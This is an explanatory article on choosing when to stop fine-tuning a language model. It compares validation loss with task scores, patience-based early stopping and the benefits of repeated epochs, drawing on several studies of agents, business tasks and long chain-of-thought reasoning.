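# When to stop fine-tuning a language model: late gains, sudden drops and the choice of checkpoint

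## What is measured during a fine-tuning run, and why stop early?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller, chosen dataset. A company might fine-tune a general model on its best customer-service replies, and a research group might use worked solutions to mathematics problems. The developer has to decide how long to train and which of the copies saved along the way to keep. The standard advice, which is older than language models, is to track the error on examples held out of the training and stop when it no longer falls. For a language model, that error can mean how low a probability the model gives to a reference answer, or how often the model fails when it writes an answer itself. In long fine-tuning runs, one of these can rise while the other falls, so the stopping point can depend on which one the developer watches.

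### The parts of a run

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *Speech and Language Processing* that the model then conditions on its own earlier output as well as on the prompt.

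Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, most of it from the web. Supervised fine-tuning then uses the same kind of training signal on prompts paired with reference answers. This training raises the probability that the model gives to each answer when it receives the prompt. The method is called "supervised" because people (or a stronger model) supply the answers to imitate.

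Training proceeds in steps. At each step, the training program takes a small batch of examples, computes how far the model's predictions are from the reference tokens, works out which direction to move each weight to reduce that error, and moves it a little. An epoch is one full pass over the training data, which takes 100 steps with 1,600 examples in batches of 16. *The Craft of Post-Training* (No Starch Press, 2026), a practitioners' guide, gives a typical configuration with three epochs, so a run of fifty is very long by that standard.

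The learning rate sets the size of those small moves. The guide puts it at $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ for fine-tuning, about a hundredth of the pretraining rate, because larger updates can wipe out the model's existing general abilities. The learning-rate schedule determines how the rate changes during a run. The rate can stay constant, but more often it climbs over the first part of the run (the first tenth, in the guide's configuration) and then decays along a cosine curve to near zero at the planned end. Under a decaying schedule, a checkpoint from halfway through a ten-epoch run differs from the final checkpoint of a five-epoch run, because the longer run is still making sizeable updates at that point, while the shorter run's rate has fallen to near zero.

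A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in the run, and the final checkpoint is the one from the planned end. At 16-bit precision, a checkpoint takes up about 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights and 140 for one with 70 billion, so a hundred checkpoints of even the smaller model can fill more than a terabyte. Many setups therefore delete old checkpoints during the run. The guide's configuration saves one every 500 steps and keeps three, so a checkpoint from early in a long run may be deleted before anyone needs it.

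Memory is the other practical limit. Updating every weight of a 7-billion-weight model takes roughly 112 gigabytes, not counting the intermediate results of the computation, and a large GPU holds 80. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids most of that memory use by leaving the original weights fixed and training small matrices added to them. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA of rank 16 trains two thin matrices with 131,072 numbers in total, and their product is added to the original matrix. According to No Starch Press, the 7-billion-weight model then fits on consumer hardware with 24 gigabytes.

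### Validation loss

Before training starts, the developer sets some of the prompt-and-answer pairs aside. This validation set plays no part in the weight updates. Every so often the program runs the current model over it and computes the validation loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the reference answers. For one prompt $x$ with reference answer $y_1, \dots, y_T$ it is

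$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability under the current weights $\theta$. For a whole validation set the sum usually runs over the tokens of all the answers, and $T$ is their total number. Prompt tokens normally don't count, since the model will receive the prompt ready-made. And because the average is per token, a 2,000-token solution weighs forty times as much as a 50-token one.

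Suppose a reference answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is their mean, 0.77. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0. The loss has no upper limit, and a single token given a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 to the sum before averaging.

Many papers report perplexity instead, which Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines as the exponential of the same average:

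$$\text{PPL} = \exp(L)$$

The perplexity in the three-token example is 2.15, roughly the uncertainty of an even choice between two tokens. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 10, and a loss of 1.8 to about 6. The loss minimum is the point in a run where validation loss is lowest. Perplexity is also lowest there, because it is the exponential of the loss and so rises and falls with it. Jurafsky and Martin warn against comparing perplexities between models that split text into tokens differently, but this doesn't affect comparisons within a single run, where the tokenizer stays the same.

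In the formula, the probability of each token depends on $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$, the *correct* earlier tokens. Even if the model would have chosen the wrong third token, the calculation uses the right one when it moves to the fourth. This is called teacher forcing. It makes both training and validation fast, because the program has the whole answer and can compute every position at once. However, supervised training never makes the model continue from its own imperfect text. No Starch Press explains that this creates a mismatch with real use, where the model must do so and errors compound.

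### Task performance

Task performance is how well the model does when it generates its own answers or actions and a person or program scores them. For a mathematics problem, the score may depend only on the final number. For an agent, a model that acts in an environment over many steps, the score may be whether it completed the task. Nothing corrects the text during generation, so a wrong token stays in and everything after it depends on it.

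A model can score well on a task despite a poor validation loss, or score badly despite a good one. Suppose the reference answer is "The train arrives at 9:40" and the model writes "9:40". A scorer that checks the time marks this correct, but the validation loss may be poor because the model gave a low probability to "The" as the first word. Conversely, a model that gives every correct token of a 200-token solution a probability of 0.95 has a loss of only 0.05, but if it samples its tokens, it will reproduce that solution word for word about once in 28,000 attempts. Most of the differences may be harmless rewordings, but some will be wrong digits that make the rest of the solution wrong, and the average loss does not distinguish between the two.

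The score also depends on how the text is generated. With greedy decoding, the program always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output each time. With sampling, it picks tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, so the score varies between repeated tests even when the weights do not change.

Developers watch the loss anyway, largely because it is quick to check. A No Starch Press guide ranks the available checks by the time they take: reading the loss curves takes seconds, generating and reading answers to fifty varied prompts takes hours, and a formal evaluation takes days to weeks. The loss also needs no scorer, and a good scorer is hard to build for qualities like tone or usefulness. The guide recommends starting with the loss curves, but warns that a model with excellent validation loss can still produce outputs that fail.

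### The classical argument for stopping

The case for early stopping comes from much smaller networks, and Prechelt set it out in *Early Stopping* in 1998. As training proceeds, the error on the training set keeps falling. The error on held-out examples falls at first, then rises because the network has begun to overfit, which means it fits peculiarities of the training examples that do not carry over to new ones. In a language model, enough overfitting ends in memorisation, where the model's top prediction matches nearly every token of its training answers. If the held-out error is a fair estimate of the error in real use, the best weights are those from the point where the held-out error was lowest, and training beyond that point is at best a waste.

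Noise in the data is part of the reason to stop early. The online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, in *Generalization in Deep Learning*, summarises research in which networks tended to fit correctly labelled examples first and mislabelled ones only later. A run that ends in between learns the general pattern without the mistakes. The chapter adds that early stopping tends to bring no significant improvement when the labels are clean and the classes are truly separable. It is not obvious whether fine-tuning meets these conditions. Developers often check their reference answers carefully, but a free-form answer is rarely the only right one, and the textbook treats such variability, like noise, as a reason to stop early.

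Real validation curves are also more irregular than the textbook curve. Prechelt shows one with 16 local minima before severe overfitting begins at about epoch 400. The first deep dip comes at epoch 45 and the lowest point at epoch 205. Compared with stopping soon after the first deep dip, training to epoch 400 would have taken about seven times as long and lowered the validation error by 1.1%. On average over 1,296 training runs on twelve problems, slower stopping rules took about four times as long and improved generalisation by about 4%.

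Those figures seem to favor stopping early, but Prechelt's networks had at most 32 hidden units, and he used the same squared error to train them, decide when to stop and judge the result. Lower held-out error therefore meant a better network almost by definition, apart from the noise of a finite validation set. With a language model, inferring improvement from a lower curve needs its own justification, because the curve shows loss and the developer usually wants task performance.

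### The patience rule

In its simplest form the procedure ends the run as soon as the held-out error is higher than at the previous check. On a curve with 16 local minima that would often be far too soon. One of the alternatives that Prechelt tested was to wait for several successive increases. The usual rule today counts checks without improvement, and it has two settings, a patience $p$ and a minimum improvement $\delta$:

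1. After each evaluation, compare the validation loss with the lowest value so far.
2. If it is lower by more than $\delta$, record it as the new best, save the checkpoint and set the counter to zero.
3. Otherwise add one to the counter.
4. When the counter reaches $p$, end the run and keep the best checkpoint.

The patience rule both ends the run and chooses the checkpoint. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) separates these two decisions. A developer can also train for the full planned length and choose among all the checkpoints afterwards. People use "early stopping" loosely for both practices, but only a full-length run lets the developer inspect what happens after the point where the patience rule would have stopped training.

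Apicella and colleagues also distinguish the loss used for training, the criterion used to choose a checkpoint, and the metric used to evaluate it. No criterion was best in all their experiments. When all the checkpoints were available, choosing by the target metric often did as well as choosing by validation loss, or better. When the target metric was also used to decide when to stop training, it could do worse. They trained only classifiers, with small networks on tabular data and larger ones on images, so the effects may differ in size for language models, but the same distinctions apply.

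Commercial services have built the loss-based rule into their products. Together AI's *Early stopping*, a documentation page for its fine-tuning service, describes an option that halts a job when validation loss stops improving and returns the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss as the final model. The customer has to switch it on. Its defaults are a patience of two evaluations, a $\delta$ of zero and one initial evaluation that does not count against the patience. It is available for both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

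In the page's example, a customer asks for five epochs, or 120 steps, with ten evaluations, one every 12 steps. The loss is lowest at step 48, the end of the second epoch. The evaluations at steps 60 and 72 show no improvement, so the run stops at step 72, after three epochs. The customer receives the checkpoint from step 48 and a refund for the 48 steps that never ran. This is sensible for someone who wants to avoid paying for useless training, but nobody finds out what the fourth and fifth epochs would have done to the model's answers.

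Task performance may keep improving after the loss reaches its minimum, and a run stopped by patience would miss this late gain. Performance may also fall sharply between neighbouring checkpoints. Because of such a sudden drop, a developer who trains for longer and keeps the final checkpoint could end up with a bad one.

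## Where do results keep improving after the validation loss has turned up?

Researchers have to train past the loss minimum, let the model generate its own answers at several later checkpoints, and score them to see what a patience rule would have missed. This is slow for agents, because the model must work through every test task again at each checkpoint. Outside long reasoning data, the most detailed results date from 2026 and come from models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters. In these results, task performance does not generally start to fall when the loss starts to rise. It is less clear how often performance keeps improving, and for how long.

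### Fifty epochs in two simulated worlds

Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, trained agents for up to 50 epochs and scored them every five. The agents worked in two text-only environments. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the agent reads a description of a room and a goal, such as putting a clean plate in a cabinet. It then has up to 50 actions, such as "open cabinet 4", to reach the goal, and each episode counts as either a success or a failure. ScienceWorld contains exercises from an elementary-school science curriculum, such as boiling a substance or finding its melting point. Its episodes are scored from −1 to 1, and Ferraz and colleagues counted only a score of 1 as success.

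They divided the tasks in each environment into an easy group and a hard group, and trained only on the easy one. In ALFWorld, the easy tasks are putting an object somewhere, cleaning an object and then putting it somewhere, and examining an object under a lamp. The hard tasks involve heating an object, cooling it, or placing two objects. The model saw no demonstrations of the hard tasks during training, so success on them requires some transfer from the easy ones. The training data were recordings of successful episodes by a scripted expert, about 1,700 for ALFWorld and 2,200 for ScienceWorld.

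The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which without fine-tuning completed only 8 of the 73 easy ALFWorld test tasks and 2 of the 61 hard ones. Ferraz and colleagues trained it with LoRA at rank 8 and a constant learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$. They used dropout, which randomly switches off part of the input to the added LoRA matrices during training, but not weight decay, a common safeguard against overfitting that pulls weights towards zero. The constant rate makes it easier to attribute late improvements to the extra passes over the data, because under a decaying schedule they could come from the shrinking updates instead. It also means that the checkpoint at epoch 10 is essentially what a planned 10-epoch run would have produced.

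They tried two versions of the agent in each environment. One worked from the task alone, and the other also received recordings of similar past episodes in its prompt during both training and testing.

On ALFWorld, validation loss typically reached its minimum within the first few epochs and then rose steadily, but success on both the easy and the hard tasks could keep improving much later. Success on the hard tasks often rose well beyond epoch 10, and in several settings the best checkpoint came near the end of the 50 epochs. Results on ScienceWorld were broadly similar. However, Ferraz and colleagues also note "occasional late-training instabilities" in some settings, including sharp drops at certain checkpoints.

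The size of the late gains is hard to tell because Ferraz and colleagues show the results as curves, with no table of scores. They mention no repeat runs for these curves and list a single random seed, so each curve probably shows one run. The ALFWorld test sets are also small. Solving one more or one fewer hard task changes the success rate by 1.6 percentage points, and five tasks change it by 8. When the same researchers tested another model of similar size on ALFWorld with three seeds, the standard deviation was usually under 2 points but reached 6.2 in the least stable setting. The exact epoch of a peak therefore means little, but a rise over many checkpoints in both environments is harder to put down to chance.

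The hard-task curves also compare different kinds of task, because the validation loss comes from held-out demonstrations of the *easy* tasks. A model could, without any paradox, become worse at predicting how the expert cleans a plate while it becomes better at heating one. The easy-task curves are the fairer test, since their loss and success rate concern the same kinds of task. They show late improvement too, although Ferraz and colleagues found it especially on the hard tasks.

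Because of this finding, they ignored the loss minimum in their main comparisons and trained for a fixed 10 epochs on ALFWorld and 30 on ScienceWorld, as a compromise between performance, compute and robustness. They recommend considering even longer runs when performance on unfamiliar tasks matters most.

### Twelve runs on a search task

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), by researchers at Stanford and New York University, has much shorter runs but reports the score of every checkpoint. The agent answers questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. It searches an archived copy of Wikipedia, receives three excerpts per search, and must answer within five turns.

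The researchers collected demonstrations from a large model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, and trained all the weights of a small one, Qwen2.5-3B, to imitate them. Their four datasets covered the same 1,000 questions, with one, two, three or four demonstrations per question. They trained on each dataset for three, five and seven epochs in twelve separate runs, all with a cosine schedule. After every epoch they had the model answer 3,000 held-out questions. They computed the validation loss on demonstrations for another 818 questions.

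Eleven of the twelve runs have a logged loss curve. In ten of those, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was the one from the first epoch. The best score in all eleven came at epoch 3 or later. Choosing by loss would have cost between 2.1 and 6.7 percentage points, with a median of 3.9. (In the remaining run, a three-epoch one, the score peaked at epoch 2, by 52.4% to 52.3%.)

The table shows the improvement over the seven-epoch runs as the percentage of held-out questions that the model answered correctly after each epoch.

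| Demonstrations per question | Epoch 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4 | 49.3 | 51.7 | 51.1 | 51.7 | 52.1 | 51.8 |
| 2 | 48.0 | 50.3 | 51.0 | 51.8 | 51.7 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| 3 | 48.6 | 50.5 | 52.0 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 52.3 | 52.6 |
| 4 | 50.0 | 50.7 | 52.1 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 52.7 | 53.9 |

Each score has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8 points either way, because the model answered each question only once. Picking the highest of seven scores exaggerates the gain a little, because the highest score is probably partly due to chance. Comparing the final checkpoint with the first-epoch one avoids this bias, because the end of the run was fixed in advance. The final checkpoint scored higher in all twelve runs, by 1.6 to 6.6 points.

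The decaying learning rate probably doesn't explain the improvement by itself. With one demonstration per question, the three-epoch run's learning rate had decayed almost to zero by the end of epoch 3, and the run scored 49.7%. The seven-epoch run still had a fairly high learning rate at that point and scored 51.7%. The difference is within the noise, but if decay alone explained the improvement, the three-epoch run should have scored higher.

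A more plausible worry is that one epoch was very little training, which would explain why the scores kept rising but not why the loss turned up so early. On the smallest dataset, an epoch was 46 weight updates, and scores rose most there, by 6.4 points between the first and last epochs of the seven-epoch run, compared with 2.9 to 4.0 points on the larger datasets. But if the model had only needed more updates, the loss would have kept falling for longer too. Instead, it reached its minimum after about one epoch, even on datasets where an epoch contained several times as many updates. It also rose in steps, jumping at each epoch boundary, when the model began to see the same demonstrations again. The upturn in the loss seems to have depended more on the repetition of the data than on the number of updates.

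The researchers made 36 further HotpotQA runs on datasets that also included the large model's continuations of the small model's own attempts. The first-epoch checkpoint scored lowest in all 36, but the comparison with validation loss covers only the twelve runs on plain demonstrations.

The same paper reports results on ALFWorld for a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The researchers did 15 training runs of eight epochs, saved a checkpoint every half epoch, and tested each checkpoint on 96 games, played eight times each. In every run, the best checkpoint fell between epochs 5 and 8. In a separate run with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the success rate in unfamiliar houses rose from 58.4% after the first epoch to 77.2% after the eighth. Training for several epochs clearly helped these agents, but the paper reports no validation loss for the ALFWorld runs, so it is unclear whether the gains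 came after a loss minimum.

### Four business tasks

Both of those studies concern agents that take many steps. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) studied a setting closer to ordinary commercial fine-tuning. They work at Baseten, an AI infrastructure company, and used data from four customers' tasks, identified only as security, leasing, support and docs. For each task, they ran one, two, four or eight epochs on 5,000 examples. They trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model, each with about 8 billion parameters, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and added a smaller set of runs with Qwen3-1.7B.

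Each length was a separate run with its own complete learning-rate schedule, so all the results come from final checkpoints.

Validation loss reached its lowest point by about two epochs and then rose for the rest of the eight-epoch runs, for every task, both 8-billion-parameter models and both training methods. It rose by 40 to 120% on the harder tasks, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model overfitted even more. But O'Neill and colleagues report that the task score, from an evaluation the company had built with each customer, "holds or rises through eight epochs".

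That phrase covers both a rising score and a level one, and elsewhere in the same section they lean towards the level one. They write that extra passes "do not reliably improve the task" and that the judged score does not improve past about two epochs. The statements are compatible if the score rose in some combinations of model and task and stayed level in most, but they don't support a general claim that eight epochs beat two. Fine-tuning did help a great deal on three of the four tasks, raising the score by 0.32 to 0.66 over the original model's by the eighth epoch, but most of that improvement seems to have come by the second.

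A follow-up with 10,000 and 15,000 examples doesn't settle whether task scores keep improving after the validation loss rises, because each score rested on only 50 test examples. O'Neill and colleagues trained for one, two and four epochs. The four-epoch run always had a higher validation loss than the better of the two shorter runs, but the task score sometimes peaked at four epochs. If a model passes half of 50 test cases, the 95% interval runs from roughly 36 to 64%, which is too wide to detect a gain like the one on HotpotQA.

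The scoring method also makes stable scores more likely. To create the training data, a model drafted an answer, an evaluator explained what was wrong with it, and the model revised the draft until it passed. The same kind of evaluation then scored the fine-tuned models. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that their judge is therefore not independent of the training objective. A model that imitates the training answers more and more closely should keep passing, even if it is losing abilities that the evaluation doesn't cover. On a separate test of general instruction-following, scores fell with longer training in about half the cases.

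### Earlier sightings

Researchers knew well before these experiments that a model's answers can keep improving after its validation loss starts to rise. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) report this in the methods section of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They fine-tuned GPT-3 for 16 epochs on answers written by contractors. Validation loss showed overfitting after one epoch, but further epochs improved people's ratings of the model's answers. Further training also improved the score from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer, and Ouyang and colleagues used that score to choose the final checkpoint. They credit a 2021 paper by Wu and colleagues with a similar observation.

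A year later, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMa model for 15 epochs on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. Perplexity on 2,000 held-out question-and-answer pairs from Stack Exchange rose with further training, but so did ChatGPT's ratings of the model's answers. Because perplexity was no guide to the quality of the generated text, they picked checkpoints by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, after reading outputs for 50 held-out prompts.

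These two papers suggest that the pattern is not confined to the small models of the 2026 experiments, since the largest GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. However, both papers concern general assistant behaviour, which is scored by someone's preference rather than by the number of tasks completed.

*Instruct-SkillMix* (2024) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 4,000 examples for 15 epochs. After each epoch, it measured the model's win rate on 100 held-out instructions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's answer, adjusted for length because such judges tend to favour longer answers. The checkpoint from epoch 11 did best. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate benchmark of 805 instructions, it had a win rate of 29.77%, against 16.5% for what appears to be the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss. The paper chose epoch 11 using other prompts, so a lucky score on the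 benchmark can't explain the gap. However, this is only one training run, and a preference between two answers is a less objective measure than success at a task.

### An improving score or a level one?

If the task score stays level while the validation loss rises, the loss has stopped tracking task performance, but a late gain requires the score to rise. With a level score, a developer can stop at the loss minimum and skip the remaining epochs without hurting task performance, whereas stopping there when a late gain would have followed leaves them with a worse model.

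Telling the two apart requires the score at the loss minimum, the score at a later checkpoint, and a rough estimate of the noise in both. With 3,000 questions and accuracy near 50%, a difference of about 2.5 points or more between two scores is unlikely to be chance. This figure treats the two tests as independent, but they share the same questions, so the true threshold is probably somewhat lower. On HotpotQA, ten of the twelve runs improve by more than 2.5 points from the first to the final epoch, which is a clear late gain.

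Most of the improvement came by epoch 3, however. Between epochs 3 and 7 of the four longest runs, the scores changed by +0.1, −0.1, +0.6 and +1.8 points, all within the noise, while the validation loss kept rising. The runs therefore show a late gain lasting about two epochs, then a plateau. Someone who compared only epochs 3 and 7 would conclude that longer training made no difference, and might attribute the improvement to all seven epochs if they compared epochs 1 and 7 instead.

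The business tasks look more like the plateau. O'Neill and colleagues did separate runs of only one, two, four and eight epochs, and the loss was lowest near two. Any improvement after that was too small or too inconsistent for them to recommend longer training. The ALFWorld and ScienceWorld runs of Ferraz and colleagues are the main evidence here that gains can continue for tens of epochs after the loss minimum, particularly on unfamiliar tasks. Repeating those runs with several seeds and a larger test set would show how much of the gain is reliable.

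## Why can training on long reasoning need many passes over the same data?

Repetition appears to help most when the training answers are long. In long reasoning data, each answer contains a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before the final result. These answers are expensive because developers usually have to generate them with a stronger model and then check them. Developers therefore need to know whether a tenth pass over the same answers helps more than a first pass over new ones.

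Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) compared different numbers of epochs and dataset sizes in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They point out that published recipes range from two epochs on more than two million examples to 15 epochs on a curated set, usually with no comparison of other choices.

### Trading examples for passes

They fixed the number of weight updates and varied how many different examples the model saw. With 51,200 updates of one example each, a model can see 51,200 examples once, 25,600 examples twice, or 400 examples 128 times. They fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Olmo3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. The data covered mathematics, coding, instruction-following and general conversation, and no example exceeded 10,000 tokens.

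The models then took three tests. AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 are editions of an American mathematics competition, each with 30 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. GPQA has graduate-level science questions with four options each. The table gives the average score over the three tests for runs of 51,200 updates. The number in brackets is the percentage of training tokens for which the model's top prediction was correct.

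| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 (75.7) | 15.0 (76.6) | 8.4 (76.6) |
| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6 (78.8) | 18.9 (79.4) | 16.2 (81.5) |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 (84.1) | 25.4 (84.2) | 21.8 (88.5) |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 (92.2) | 33.4 (91.6) | 29.1 (96.1) |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 (98.0) | 37.6 (97.7) | 25.7 (99.9) |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 (100) | 36.2 (100) | 22.9 (100) |
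| 64 | 800 | 38.9 (100) | 34.4 (100) | 18.7 (100) |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 (100) | 30.4 (100) | 12.4 (100) |

Olmo3-7B more than doubled its score between 1 and 32 epochs. Qwen3-8B peaked at 16 epochs and Qwen3-4B at 8. Even at 128 epochs, both Qwen3 models did better than after a single pass over 128 times as many examples.

All three models stopped improving at about the point where they had memorised the training data, so Kopiczko and colleagues propose memorisation as a signal to stop adding epochs. Relying on validation loss would have meant stopping Olmo3-7B too early, because the loss rose with the number of epochs while the test scores improved. How much a model memorised depended mainly on the number of epochs and hardly at all on the size of the dataset. After 16 epochs, Olmo3-7B predicted nearly every training token correctly, whether it had 200 examples or 3,200.

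From each row of the table to the next, the number of epochs doubles and the number of examples halves, so the decline of Qwen3-4B after eight epochs could come from too much repetition or from too few examples. New examples can still help when the number of epochs is fixed. In a second experiment, Olmo3-7B was trained for sixteen epochs on mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-8B. Its average score was 26.1% with 400 solutions and 35.5% with 1,600. With solutions from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, the same increase in data made almost no difference (20.6% and 20.8%).

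Kopiczko and colleagues picked the learning rate that worked best for one epoch on 51,200 examples and used it throughout. If this choice favoured any run, it should be the one-epoch run, so it probably did not favour repetition. The runs in the table also share the same number of updates and shape of learning-rate schedule, so learning-rate decay can't explain the differences.

However, each cell comes from a separate run with its own decaying learning rate, so the table doesn't show how scores would change during one long run. The runs also used only one random seed, so a difference of a point or two means little.

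### Incorrect reasoning worked too

Repetition gave the same benefit whether the solutions ended in right or wrong answers, which suggests that it doesn't help by teaching the model correct solutions. Kopiczko and colleagues split the Qwen3-8B solutions by whether the final answer was right, and trained Olmo3-7B on each set. After 16 epochs on 400 examples, the model trained on wrong answers scored 29.3% on GPQA, 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 33.3% on AIME 2025. The model trained on right answers scored 23.4%, 37.3% and 34.2%.

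These are single runs on small tests, so they don't establish that wrong answers are better to train on. A solution with a wrong final answer may also contain many correct steps, and the problems that Qwen3-8B failed were probably harder, which may have made them more useful to learn from. But the result makes it unlikely that the models improved mainly by learning from correct solutions. They may instead have learned how to carry out long reasoning, including how to finish it.

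### Learning to finish

A model scores zero on a question if it never reaches a final answer, however good its reasoning. Olmo3-7B finished an average of 24% of its answers across the three tests after one epoch, compared with 89% after 32. The unfinished answers reached the 30,000-token limit, which is three times the length of the longest training example.

An appendix to the paper separates finishing from correctness for Olmo3-7B on GPQA, using 198 questions with four attempts at each. (The overall scores are a few points higher than in the paper's main results for the same settings.)

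| Epochs | Answers finished | Correct, out of all answers | Correct, out of finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.8% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| 4 | 61.6% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| 16 | 98.6% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

The overall score is the share of answers the model finishes multiplied by its accuracy on those answers. Between 1 and 16 epochs, that share more than tripled while the accuracy stayed roughly level, so arithmetically the whole gain comes from finishing more answers.

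The reasoning may still have improved. The one-epoch model probably finished the easier questions more often, in which case the 16-epoch model kept the same accuracy on a harder set. But the one-epoch model could have achieved part of the gain on GPQA by guessing. It left 548 of its 792 answers unfinished. If it had guessed one of the four options each time, it would have been right about 137 more times and scored about 31%, closing almost two thirds of the gap to the 16-epoch model. Guessing would not help on AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, but the paper gives this breakdown only for GPQA.

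Users benefit from finished answers either way, but the distinction matters to a developer who wants to know what the extra epochs improved, because there may be quicker ways to make a model stop and answer. The developer could force a final answer from each unfinished attempt, then compare the one-epoch and 16-epoch models again to see how much of the advantage remains.

It is also unclear why a model needs repetition to learn to finish its reasoning. Each update used one complete example, so the one-epoch model saw as many endings as the 16-epoch model, and practice at stopping can't be the whole explanation. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that models need to see the same reasoning several times to learn the convention of concluding it, but they found no definite mechanism and describe the effect as an open problem.

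### One run, tested along the way

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, tested successive checkpoints of the same run, which shows how performance changes during training, something the grid leaves out. They trained only on mathematics but tested the models on other subjects as well as mathematics. The training data were 20,480 problems with long solutions from Qwen3-32B whose final answers had passed an automatic check. Their main run fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base for eight epochs, or 640 updates with batches of 256, under a cosine learning-rate schedule.

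The table gives average scores over three random seeds. GPQA-Diamond is a 198-question version of the science test, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IFEval tests whether the model follows explicit instructions, such as to use a required format.

| Updates | Epochs | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | Tokens per GPQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14.7 | 41.8 | 37.5 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
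| 10 | 1/8 | 13.7 | 42.1 | 38.0 | 59.4 | 1,300 |
| 20 | 1/4 | 24.3 | 29.3 | 15.5 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 40 | 1/2 | 39.1 | 40.3 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 19,200 |
| 80 | 1 | 48.3 | 46.1 | 42.0 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 160 | 2 | 55.3 | 51.7 | 48.2 | 61.7 | 14,100 |
| 320 | 4 | 61.3 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 480 | 6 | 66.8 | 63.6 | 54.9 | 69.6 | 9,400 |
| 640 | 8 | 66.0 | 63.4 | 54.5 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

Outside mathematics, scores fell sharply at first, then rose well above their starting values. The low point came at update 20, a quarter of the way through the first epoch, while the learning rate was still rising. Testing only at the end of each epoch would have missed the fall on science and programming. On instruction-following, the model regained its original score only sometime between the second and fourth epochs.

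Ren and colleagues saw the same dip and recovery when they switched to solutions from DeepSeek-R1, when they trained on programming instead of mathematics, and, on several of the tests, when they kept the learning rate constant. Granite-4.1-8B, from a different model family, dropped from 74.5% to 20.1% on a mathematics test before climbing to 92.9%. However, its instruction-following score never fully recovered, starting at 55.2% and ending at 42.3%.

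The answer lengths suggest that, at the low point, the model had learned to keep reasoning but not yet to conclude, much like the one-epoch models in the repetition grid. By update 20, the average GPQA answer had grown from 1,000 tokens to 23,300, although no training answer was longer than 16,384. The limit on answer length was 32,768 tokens, so many answers must have run close to it or been cut off.

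The recovery involved more than learning to stop, though. The original model wrote only about 1,000 tokens per GPQA answer, so at most about 3% of its answers can have reached the limit. Truncation therefore did little to lower its score of 41.8% (although some answers may have lacked the required format), and the rise to 63.4% needs another explanation.

Ren and colleagues counted phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck" in the GPQA answers. After one epoch, incorrect answers contained about 27 such phrases per thousand tokens, compared with 12 in correct ones. After eight epochs, the counts were about 10 in incorrect answers and 9 in correct ones. In one geometry problem, a checkpoint from halfway through the first epoch derived an unmanageable equation, its output repeatedly stated that it was stuck, and it ran out of tokens. The final checkpoint made an arithmetic error on the same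 problem, found it by solving the problem a second way, and corrected it. Counting phrases is a crude way to measure reasoning, but the counts fit the idea that the model first imitates the style of long reasoning and only later learns to use it.

This makes response length a useful sign of training progress. A developer can measure it without a scorer, and answers that are still very long or getting shorter suggest that the model may have more to gain. The trend matters more than the length itself, because length also depends on the task. The same final model used about 16,600 tokens on an AIME problem and 9,000 on a GPQA question.

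### Passes or updates?

Training for eight epochs involves both more repetition and more weight updates than training for one. To separate these effects, Ren and colleagues compared the main run with two others that also had 640 updates but used smaller batches.

| Examples | Epochs | Batch size | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 48.0 | 46.8 | 45.4 | 59.8 |
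| 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 61.7 | 59.9 | 51.7 | 63.4 |
| 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 66.0 | 63.3 | 55.1 | 68.9 |

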